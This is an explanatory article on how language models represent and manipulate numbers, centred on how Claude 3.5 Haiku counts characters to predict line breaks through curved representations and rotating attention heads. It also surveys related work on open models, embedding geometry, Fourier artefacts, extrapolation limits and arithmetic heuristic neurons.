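Language models also do arithmetic on text that contains no numbers. Lines in emails, court rulings and source code often break at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

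In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, including the space before it, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so Haiku writes the word. The input doesn't include the character count of each token, and Haiku has to infer the line width from the earlier lines.

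For systematic tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

### A straight line through a twisted curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. It would be natural to conclude that Haiku stores the count along a line. But a probe needs only one direction in which the count rises steadily, and ignores all the others. Suppose a model placed each count n from 1 to 150 on one turn of a helix:

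cos(2πn/150), sin(2πn/150), n/150

The third coordinate alone gives the count exactly, yet it accounts for less than 8% of the variation among these vectors.

To see what the probe misses, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count and computed the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages follow a curve resembling a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

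An R² of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of 4 or 5 characters, about the length of a token, because counts up to 150 have a standard deviation of roughly 33 to 43, depending on the mix of line widths. A set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, had a typical error of 5, so the count at this early layer is imprecise with either method.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionary had 10 million features, and ten of them tracked the character count.

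Each of the ten features is active over a limited range of counts, and its activation rises to a peak and then falls. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between the two peaks. The ranges get wider as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

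One can therefore describe the same activity by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position along a curve. The features were more useful for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know to separate the count from the line width. The curve was more useful for explanation, because comparing two numbers is a simple rotation in terms of curves but looks like a complicated set of interactions between features.

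*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when sparse autoencoders capture a curve. A small group of features can span the space that contains the curve, or many features can each cover a short piece of it. In the second case, looking at features one at a time rarely reveals the curve.

In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts in much the same way, which suggests that the division is not arbitrary and that a larger dictionary would not just cut the curve into more pieces. Some features did split, though. Of three that cover counts from about 20 to 45, one is active at all line widths, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

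### Ringing

Haiku could have given each count its own direction, but that would take 150 dimensions and make 41 as different from 42 as from 142. A line takes only one dimension, but it crowds the counts together. If no vector can be longer than 1, the best a line can do is to space 150 counts evenly from −1 to 1, which puts neighbours 0.013 apart. Three equal circles with periods 150, 75 and 50 take six dimensions. Under the same limit on length, they put neighbours 0.09 apart, nearly seven times as far. (The circles would also put 150 next to 1. Haiku's curve can't close up like that, because a linear probe could then reach an R² of at most 0.83.)

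Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. A plot of similarity against distance would then have one narrow peak and be flat elsewhere. Building such a peak takes many waves, but six dimensions have room for only a few, and leaving out the rest produces ripples in the plot.

Gurnee and colleagues show this with points on a circle that they compress into five dimensions, enough for a constant and two waves. If all the waves are equally strong and the circle has 150 points, the similarity of two points d apart is

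(1 + 2cos(2πd/150) + 2cos(4πd/150)) / 5

This is 1 at a distance of 0, falls to 0 at 30 and to −0.25 at 45, returns to 0 at 60, and reaches 0.2 at 75. So distant points become slightly similar again, an effect called ringing. Haiku's average vectors, its probes and its feature directions all show the same pattern. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

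Such rippled curves, which Gurnee and colleagues call optimal, are optimal only for the pattern of similarities that the model is assumed to need. Ripples alone don't show that training shaped the curve for comparing counts, because regularities in text can also bend the number lines in word embeddings, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

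### Rotating one curve onto another

Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, at the newline tokens. To find the space left, its attention heads compare this width with the character count at the current token. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The larger their dot product, the more the head attends to that earlier token.

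In the residual stream, the direction for a character count is most similar to the direction for the same line width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. The query and key weights of an attention head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head turn the two curves so that they line up with a cosine similarity close to 1, with each count matching a width slightly larger than itself. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no match.

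A single circle shows why the offset is useful. Let i be the count and k the width, and suppose the head turns the count forward by ε characters. The dot product is then

cos(2π(i + ε)/150) · cos(2πk/150) + sin(2π(i + ε)/150) · sin(2πk/150) = cos(2π(k − i − ε)/150)

This score is highest when k − i equals ε, so the head attends most to the newline when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. Subtraction on a circle requires products of coordinates, which the dot product computes, so no MLP has to approximate them. More circles make the peak sharper. Ten characters away, the score is 0.91 of its maximum with one circle and 0.63 with the three circles above.

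If both quantities were on straight lines, the dot product would multiply i by k, giving a result that grows with both numbers and has no peak at any particular difference. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason for the extra dimensions. This kind of head therefore needs a curve, but the model could in principle subtract without one. A head could copy the width to the current token, where a weighted sum could subtract the count from it. The drawback is that errors in two large quantities both carry over into the small difference between them.

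A single boundary head can't reliably distinguish how many characters are left, because its response falls off on both sides of its peak. The first head Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku has sets of about three such heads in several layers, each with a different offset. In one set, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output moves almost along a line, but the sum of the three outputs follows an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

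### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, Haiku represents the characters remaining and the length of the next token in perpendicular subspaces. Both curves are now only slightly bent. Adding the two vectors gives a point for each combination, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the token fits from those where it is too long. (Gurnee and colleagues print the condition for a line break with its sign reversed.) Nearly straight representations are enough because the numbers run only from 1 to about 15 and the model only has to determine which is larger.

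On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

The features fit this account. The most influential feature in the aluminum example is active only when the next word would overrun the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

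Gurnee and colleagues think this step must involve more, for example to handle words of several tokens. Haiku does not seem to transfer the probability of every overlong word to the newline. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt, the predictions for the next word changed much more than such a rule would imply.

### How attention heads build the curve

Haiku's embeddings encode the length of each token, with lengths from 1 to 14 characters arranged roughly in a circle. Attention heads then add up these lengths. Gurnee and colleagues studied only the heads because they found that the heads affect the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

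Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. At the start of a line, each head attends only to the last newline. After a certain number of tokens, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight.

The attention pattern thus gives a rough count of tokens, which the head converts into characters at about four per token. While the head attends only to the newline, its output indicates about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If the head's range is eight tokens, at least 12 tokens have passed once the newline is out of range, so the output indicates about 48 characters. The head then raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

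Each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the heads shift their attention at different distances from the newline and write in different directions. Their sum therefore changes direction as the distance grows, tracing a curve. The nonlinearity comes from the shifting attention patterns, not from an MLP's activation function. The combined output of the five heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, which refine the first estimate, brings the total to 11 heads and raises the R² to 0.97.

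Haiku seems to compute the line width by a similar process, using a partly different set of heads. It is still unknown how the model combines several earlier lines into a single width.

### Editing the count and disrupting it

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the count from one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly at all otherwise. Removing the two-dimensional representation of the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

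They also edited the count in the aluminum example. In three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku broke the line. This experiment covers a single prompt, but its replacement vectors are averages of real activity, so they are less artificial than a fitted formula.

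Another test required no edits to the model's internals. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous newline, attend to the string "@@" in git diffs (records of changes to code), where it can mark a new starting point for the line. If the account is right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the newline correctly.

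They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Haiku had originally given the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this probability only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, mainly strings from code such as ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction badly. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to do more damage. The researchers had predicted a failure on prose from the heads' behaviour on code, so the result is good evidence for the heads' role.

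### The curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and probed every layer for the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
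| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |

All four represent the count as a smooth, ordered curve in a few dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, dictionary features also cover overlapping stretches of counts, as they do in Haiku. But the count is clearest in later layers than it is in Haiku, and three dimensions usually capture most of the curve. Even the largest version of GPT-2, GPT-2-XL, predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data is responsible.

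Even when a probe can read the character count from a model, the model doesn't necessarily predict line breaks well either. The probe does slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicts only slightly more than half as many breaks.

Every line had the same width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about 150, and this experiment can't separate the two. The curve's period, which Sinii and Balagansky estimate at about 155 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, is also hard to interpret. It may follow the line width or just reflect the range of counts in the data.

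In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) varied the line width and found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the average vectors in layer 5. Removing them increased errors at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They then asked whether a neater helix would give better line breaks. The original model missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small set of added weights to move the layer 5 vectors onto an ideal helix, without training on the model's answers. The average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the answers reduced it to 4.6.

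But the neater helix does not by itself account for the improvement. When Todd and colleagues patched it into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training barely changed the helix, raising the share of variation that an ideal helix explains from 0.69 to 0.73, whereas training on the helix raised it to 0.93. Llama needs these dimensions to break lines, but much of the improvement from either kind of training must come from changes outside them. The researchers got a similar result with the base-10 circles that Llama uses for months.

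### The same comparison in other tasks

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also uses Haiku's method, but to count things other than characters. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked the model for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the current position with the target length. One responds most strongly fairly early in the sentence, another around the middle, and the third just before the end.

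For random strings of equal length, the heads' queries and keys lie on matching curves, and in two of the three heads they match best when the position equals the target length. The similarities show ringing, as they do in Haiku. The model has to infer the target length from earlier strings, and it stores that length at the mark that closes each string. When Dunefsky and colleagues patched in the closing marks of shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length.

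They then used the heads' output to search ordinary text for other places where the model counts down, and found the ends of DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles, and cells in text tables. Two of the three researchers had also worked on Haiku, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but it covers a different model and several new tasks.

The method does not carry over to every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar looked for rotating heads in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For the indentation of Python code, Qwen has heads that rearrange the representation strongly while keeping the levels in order. The strongest rearrangement in the Gemma models was less than half as large. For the depth of nested brackets, no model needed much rearrangement, probably because the bracket tokens already carry much of the information. The bracket curve in the smaller Gemma model also barely distinguishes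 depths 2 to 10, whose average vectors are nearly identical, so its single main direction mostly separates depth 0 from the rest.

### When the curve forms

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) tracked the curve through the training of a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The curve formed fairly abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count dimensions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape.

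In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, by contrast, the circles began to form long before accuracy on new problems jumped.

During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction. Both are signs that training was leaving a saddle point, a place where the loss is nearly flat but can still fall. Smaller initial weights slowed the transition.

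The line width never changed, so this transformer could learn it as a constant. The experiment therefore shows when a model learns to count characters, but not when it learns to rotate one curve onto another.

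## What the ends of a number range do

A model's vectors for a sequence can form a closed circle if the sequence wraps around, as the months do from December to January, or an open curve if it has two ends, as the numbers from 0 to 99 do. This can happen even if the model has never done any arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues trace both shapes to how often words appear near each other in text.

They start with word embeddings, which learn one vector per word from these counts alone. They measure the association between words i and j as

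M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word by itself. M is 0 if the words meet as often as chance would predict, and positive if they meet more often. If the vectors have enough coordinates, training makes the dot product of two words' vectors roughly equal to M.

The main assumption is that M depends only on the distance between the two words, so March is as strongly associated with May as June is with August. This holds well for months and years in Wikipedia, where the association falls roughly exponentially with distance.

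### Three numbers are enough for an arch

If the similarity between numbers halves with each step, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 each have similarity 1 with themselves, neighbours have 0.5, and 1 and 3 have 0.25. If these similarities are dot products of vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their similarity. Neighbouring vectors are then 1 apart, and the vectors for 1 and 3 are √1.5, or about 1.22, apart. On a straight line they would be 2 apart, so the three points form a triangle.

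To get the coordinates that a plot of principal components would show, one first subtracts the average of the three vectors. This step, called centring, changes the similarities to:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| 3 | −0.31 | −0.14 | 0.44 |

Two patterns account for the whole table. One is (1, 0, −1), with a strength (eigenvalue) of 0.75, and the other is (1, −2, 1), with a strength of 0.42. Scaling each pattern so that its squared length equals its strength gives the coordinates of the three numbers:

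- first coordinate: 0.61, 0, −0.61
- second coordinate: 0.26, −0.53, 0.26

The first coordinate puts the numbers in order and the second separates the middle from the ends, so the points form an arch. The arch appears even though nothing in this example adds or compares numbers. A slower decline in similarity would not straighten it. If similarity fell by only 1% per step, all three points would move closer together, but the outer two would still be only 1.41 times as far apart as neighbouring points.

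If the three numbers wrapped around, 3 would be next to 1 and every pair would have a similarity of 0.5. Both patterns would then have a strength of 0.5, and the points would be evenly spaced on a circle.

### Whole and fractional frequencies

Karkada and colleagues derive the coordinates for long ranges. Let x run from −1 at one end of the range to 1 at the other, and let the association between two words be exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. If the range wraps around, the coordinates come in pairs,

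a cos(kx) and a sin(kx), with k = π, 2π, 3π and so on

Each wave fits into the range a whole number of times, and each pair forms a circle. (The association here adds up the exponential over every way round the circle, since April follows January but also precedes the next one.)

With two ends, the pairs break up. The odd-numbered coordinates are sines and the even-numbered ones are cosines minus their average, and the ends fix their frequencies:

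k = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk) for odd n

k = nπ/2 + arctan(k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)) for even n

In both cases the size of a coordinate is

a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

so slow waves get the largest coordinates. Solving these equations for σ = 1 gives:

| Coordinate | Cycles, wrapped range | Size | Cycles, range with ends | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
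| 3 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.22 | 2.02 | 0.22 |

When a number range has ends, the first coordinate completes about two thirds of a cycle, so it rises across most of the range and turns back slightly near the ends. The second coordinate is an arch, and the two together form a horseshoe whose tips curl inwards. Later coordinates add smaller, faster waves, which appear as ripples.

To test this, Karkada and colleagues computed word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and estimated σ from the same counts. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. Plotting any two coordinates of the years against each other gave the looping figures that the formulas predict, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the association between two years there no longer depends only on the distance between them. The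 internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B formed the same overall shapes for months and years. The formulas predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the coordinates well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test with the months of the year, using a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

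The shape is also hard to remove. When Karkada and colleagues erased all information about how often two months appear together, the months still formed a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" are associated with some months more than others. Ten such words were enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not restore it, because they are not associated with seasons.

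The theory only partly explains how networks represent numbers in arithmetic. The open ranges in these tests were years, not numbers in sums. Gemma also gave similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it reads years digit by digit, and distance alone does not predict that similarity. The theory accounts for the slow curve along a number line, but not for circles of period 10, which depend on how people write numbers.

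### Why a linear probe can read a curve

A linear probe has to rebuild the position x from these waves. This is difficult if the range wraps around, because x jumps from its highest value to its lowest where the two ends meet. With one circle, the probe can explain at most 61% of the variation in x. Karkada and colleagues prove that with the R slowest circles, it leaves at most about 6/(π²R) of the variation unexplained.

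The ends of an open range make the probe's task much easier. For σ = 1, the first coordinate alone gives an R² of 0.95, even though it holds only 45% of the variation among the vectors. Adding the third coordinate raises the R² to 0.99. The even-numbered coordinates do not help because they have the same value at x and −x. One should therefore expect a curve with two ends to allow a nearly perfect linear probe, like the one for Haiku's character count.

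Karkada and colleagues tested such probes on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. As they gave the probes more coordinates, the error fell at about the predicted rate.

### A bend that computes nothing

Statisticians knew about these horseshoes long before anyone looked for them in language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) plotted 401 members of the US House of Representatives by their 2005 votes. They measured the distance d between two members as the share of 669 votes on which the two differed, then replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which gives less weight to differences among large distances. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

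They then analysed a model in which the members are evenly spaced along a line from left to right. The plotting method returns the straight line when the distances are exact, but a horseshoe when they are accurate only for close neighbours. Archaeologists get the same shape when they plot finds by age, as do ecologists when they plot species by altitude.

A curve in a plot of a network's number vectors isn't evidence that the network calculates with it. As with the horseshoe in the Congress data, a curve can appear simply because the items are ordered and their similarity levels off as they get farther apart. Some bends are used in computation, such as the subtraction transformer's kink at a = b, but it took interventions to show this. A network may also use a curve that it first learned from the statistics of text, so we can't infer what a curve does from where it came from.

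### Cut-off waves and false frequencies

The ends of a range also affect the discrete Fourier transform, which researchers use to find periods. A transform of 100 numbers measures only waves that fit into the range a whole number of times. A wave of period 10 fits exactly ten times, so its whole strength appears at one frequency.

Now suppose a wave fits 10.5 times. The range cuts it off in the middle of a cycle, and its products with the test waves no longer cancel. If d is the difference in cycles between the real wave and a test wave, the transform reports a share of the full strength close to

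|sin(πd) / (πd)|

For the waves with 10 and 11 cycles, d is 0.5 and the share is 64% each. The share falls to 21% each for the waves with 9 and 12 cycles, and to 13% each for those with 8 and 13. A network with a single wave could therefore appear to have a group of neighbouring frequencies.

This probably explains why Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a peak at period 2 in GPT-J with 360 numbers but not with 361. A wave of period 2 fits 180 times into 360 numbers but 180.5 times into 361, and a remainder of half a wave weakens a peak the most. Periods 5 and 10 fit 72.2 and 36.1 times into 361 numbers, so their peaks keep 94% and 98% of their strength.

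Even a straight line produces peaks, because the Fourier transform treats the list of values as if it repeated. On the numbers 0 to 99, a line therefore appears to drop back to 0 after reaching 99. The transform assigns 61% of the line's variation to period 100, 15% to period 50 and 7% to period 33.3, so a strong peak at a period as long as the range is weak evidence for a circular representation.

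Changing the range is a simple way to check whether a period is real. With 130 numbers instead of 100, a real period of 10 stays at 10, whereas the line's main peak moves from 100 to 130. Fading the values gradually to zero at both ends before the transform also helps. This makes each peak a little wider but greatly reduces the spread to distant frequencies. Such checks would be useful for the subtraction transformer's side peaks, which are exactly one test frequency away from the main ones.

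(The open curves that Karkada and colleagues derive are affected too. Their first coordinate completes 0.65 of a cycle, so an ordinary Fourier transform has to describe it with several waves, none of which has its frequency.)

### Past the last training number

If a network learned to add numbers up to 100, what does it do with 500? When the input is a plain quantity, much depends on the activation function. In an early test from 2018, Trask and colleagues trained small networks to do nothing more than output the number they received. The training numbers ran from −5 to 5, and each network had three hidden layers of eight neurons. On numbers from −20 to 20, the error rose steeply outside the training range for every nonlinear activation function. They also tested the networks from −1,000 to 1,000, and averaged the error over 100 networks of each kind:

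| Activation function | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | below 0.0001 |
| PReLU (ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs) | 14.7 |
| Softplus | 37.6 |
| ReLU | 83.6 |
| Sigmoid (like tanh, but between 0 and 1) | 493.2 |
| Tanh | 493.7 |

Always answering 0 would give an error of 500. The tanh networks did only slightly better, with an error of 493.7, because their neurons level off once the inputs are large. Outputs that stopped at 6 or 7, just beyond the largest training number, would give about the same error. The ReLU networks' outputs kept growing, but about a sixth too fast or too slowly on average.

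On numbers beyond the training range, networks with ReLU were more accurate at adding two quantities than at subtracting them. On a scale where an untrained network scores 100, their error was 0.0 for addition and 14.5 for subtraction, compared with 43.3 and 27.3 for tanh. This may be because sums of positive numbers can keep every neuron in the linear part of ReLU, while differences can turn negative.

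Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explained much of this behaviour in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They found that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear just outside their training data. In any direction away from the origin, a straight line fits the network's outputs with an R² above 0.99. They also proved that the outputs of two-layer networks of infinite width approach such a line. ReLU networks therefore cannot follow most curved functions beyond their training data.

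Addition is linear, so ReLU networks should be able to extend it beyond the training range, and Xu and colleagues proved that very wide ones do if the training data covers every direction. Four carefully chosen examples are enough for the sum of two quantities: 1 + 0, 0 + 1, −1 + 0 and 0 + (−1). Training only on positive numbers is not enough, because no example points in a negative direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some directions were missing from the training data.

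Trask and colleagues trained ReLU networks on numbers from −5 to 5, which cover both directions, but the networks still made errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes infinitely many neurons per layer and these networks had eight.

Xu and colleagues also tried other activation functions and found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the function being learned. Tanh networks could continue a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, and cosine networks could continue a cosine. Huang and Li's sine networks, which extended modular addition to much longer sums, fit the same pattern.

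For *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 64 neurons with different activation functions to compute x² from −3 to 3, then tested them from −6 to 6. All of them fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond it, the ReLU network continued in roughly a straight line, which would give about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network came closest to x² within the test range, but it too eventually followed straight lines, and at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

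The task was squaring, so these numbers do not apply directly to addition. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can continue |x| almost without error, because the training data include its only bend. After training on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth, the network cannot continue the pattern, although it could represent all fifty. This limit also matters for addition, because the last digit of a growing sum is a sawtooth that rises from 0 to 9 and drops back. If a ReLU network learned the digit one tooth at a time, nothing would lead it to produce the next one.

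By contrast, a network that stored sums only on circles could get the last digit right however large the sum, but it would mix up sums such as 14 and 114, as Llama sometimes does.

### A gap inside the range

A gap in the middle of the training data also creates ends. Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in *Arithmetic with language models*, used such gaps to test whether a small transformer adds by manipulating digits or by computing with values. The model added two numbers from 0 to 127, each written as seven binary digits. After training on a random three quarters of the 16,384 problems, it solved all the others correctly.

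Maltoni and Ferrara then held back a block of 4,096 problems from training. When the problems in the block had similar strings of digits, accuracy was still 100%. When they had similar values, with both numbers between 32 and 95, accuracy fell to 93.7%. They conclude that the model turns the digits into values, computes the sum as a smooth function of those values, and turns the result back into digits. A smooth function is hard to learn where a whole region of values is missing, but not where the missing points are scattered.

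However, the two blocks also differ in which combinations of digits they remove from training. In binary, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose two highest digits differ, so holding back the block of values removes four of the 16 combinations of those digits in the two numbers. Holding back the block of similar strings removes none of them completely. A model that worked on digits could therefore also do worse on the block of values, because it had never seen those four combinations.

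Maltoni and Ferrara's other evidence is stronger. A linear probe could read the sum from the middle of the model with a typical error of 0.28. When they removed the directions that such probes use, accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same number of random directions did no harm. So the model depends on those directions, but they might not hold the sum as a single smooth quantity, because a linear probe could also get the sum by adding eight separately stored binary digits, each multiplied by its own weight.

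Primozic's binary adder does convert digits into a quantity and back, and there the weights show it directly.

### When the end is a number of digits

Models that read numbers as tokens have a different limit. If every number has its own token, a number that never occurred in training has an untrained vector, and no activation function can compensate for that. If the model reads digits, every digit has occurred in training, and the range is limited by the length of the longest number in the training data.

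Small transformers often fail as soon as numbers exceed their training range. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a model that answered unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly. On problems with numbers up to 19, where at least one number had two digits, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. The failure may be due as much to the unfamiliar two-digit format as to the larger numbers.

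Training on a second task can raise this limit. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition, writing the last digit first, did poorly on numbers longer than those in their training data. Models also trained on a related task with longer numbers, such as adding each pair of digits without carrying, could often add numbers up to that longer length. The results varied noticeably with the random starting point.

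How a model keeps track of each digit's place also affects how well it handles longer numbers. *Position as Probability* (2025) cites an earlier model by McLeish's team that had an explicit label for each digit's position. It was trained on 20-digit addition and got 97.9% of 100-digit problems right. The paper also cites a study in which models trained on 40 digits reached 99% on 100-digit problems with one way of encoding position and fell to 0% with others.

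## What errors reveal about the method a model uses

Two methods of addition that give the same answers when they work can still fail on different sums, or by different amounts. A model that gets the last digit right but the approximate size wrong may answer 85 instead of 95, while one that misses a carry gets a single digit wrong by one. Researchers have described arithmetic in language models as a collection of simple rules, as two parallel paths, and as the rounding of a noisy quantity, and these descriptions imply partly different errors.

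### Neurons that act like rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as "226−68=". The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and every number was a single token. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two operands and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

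In each of those MLPs, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough to keep the right answer's logit close to the highest logit when the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. This measure is more lenient than accuracy, because a right answer that comes a close second still scores well. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

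Many of these neurons respond to patterns that people can recognize. One is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Another responds to addends that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics and sorted them into five types:

- a number or result in a certain range
- a certain remainder
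- a pattern of digits, such as a 6 in the tens place
- two equal operands
- one of a few unrelated results (in division only)

To test whether a neuron follows a rule, the researchers listed all the problems that fit the rule and an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they assigned the neuron to the rule. For rules about the result, they first multiplied the neuron's activity by its effect on the right answer's logit. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. That share is less striking because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and varying the ranges, remainders and digits gives hundreds of rules that a neuron could match.

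Removing neurons provides better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Several rules apply to each problem, so the remaining ones can often still produce the answer. Removing neurons from several applicable rules at once lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero.

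Llama3-8B's errors do not seem to come from too few rules applying to a problem. When researchers compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total. The comparison does not explain why the model preferred a particular wrong answer.

A model can also solve a problem in one format and fail in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the solved version into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more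 than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the state of the shared neurons, not from separate circuits. Their result shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in each format. It is weaker evidence of why the model failed, because the copied activity already contains the right answer by these late layers.

### Rough size and last digit

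Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a stand-in for the model's MLPs that uses features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these features influenced one another. To see what a feature responds to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

One path handles the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the sum's last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

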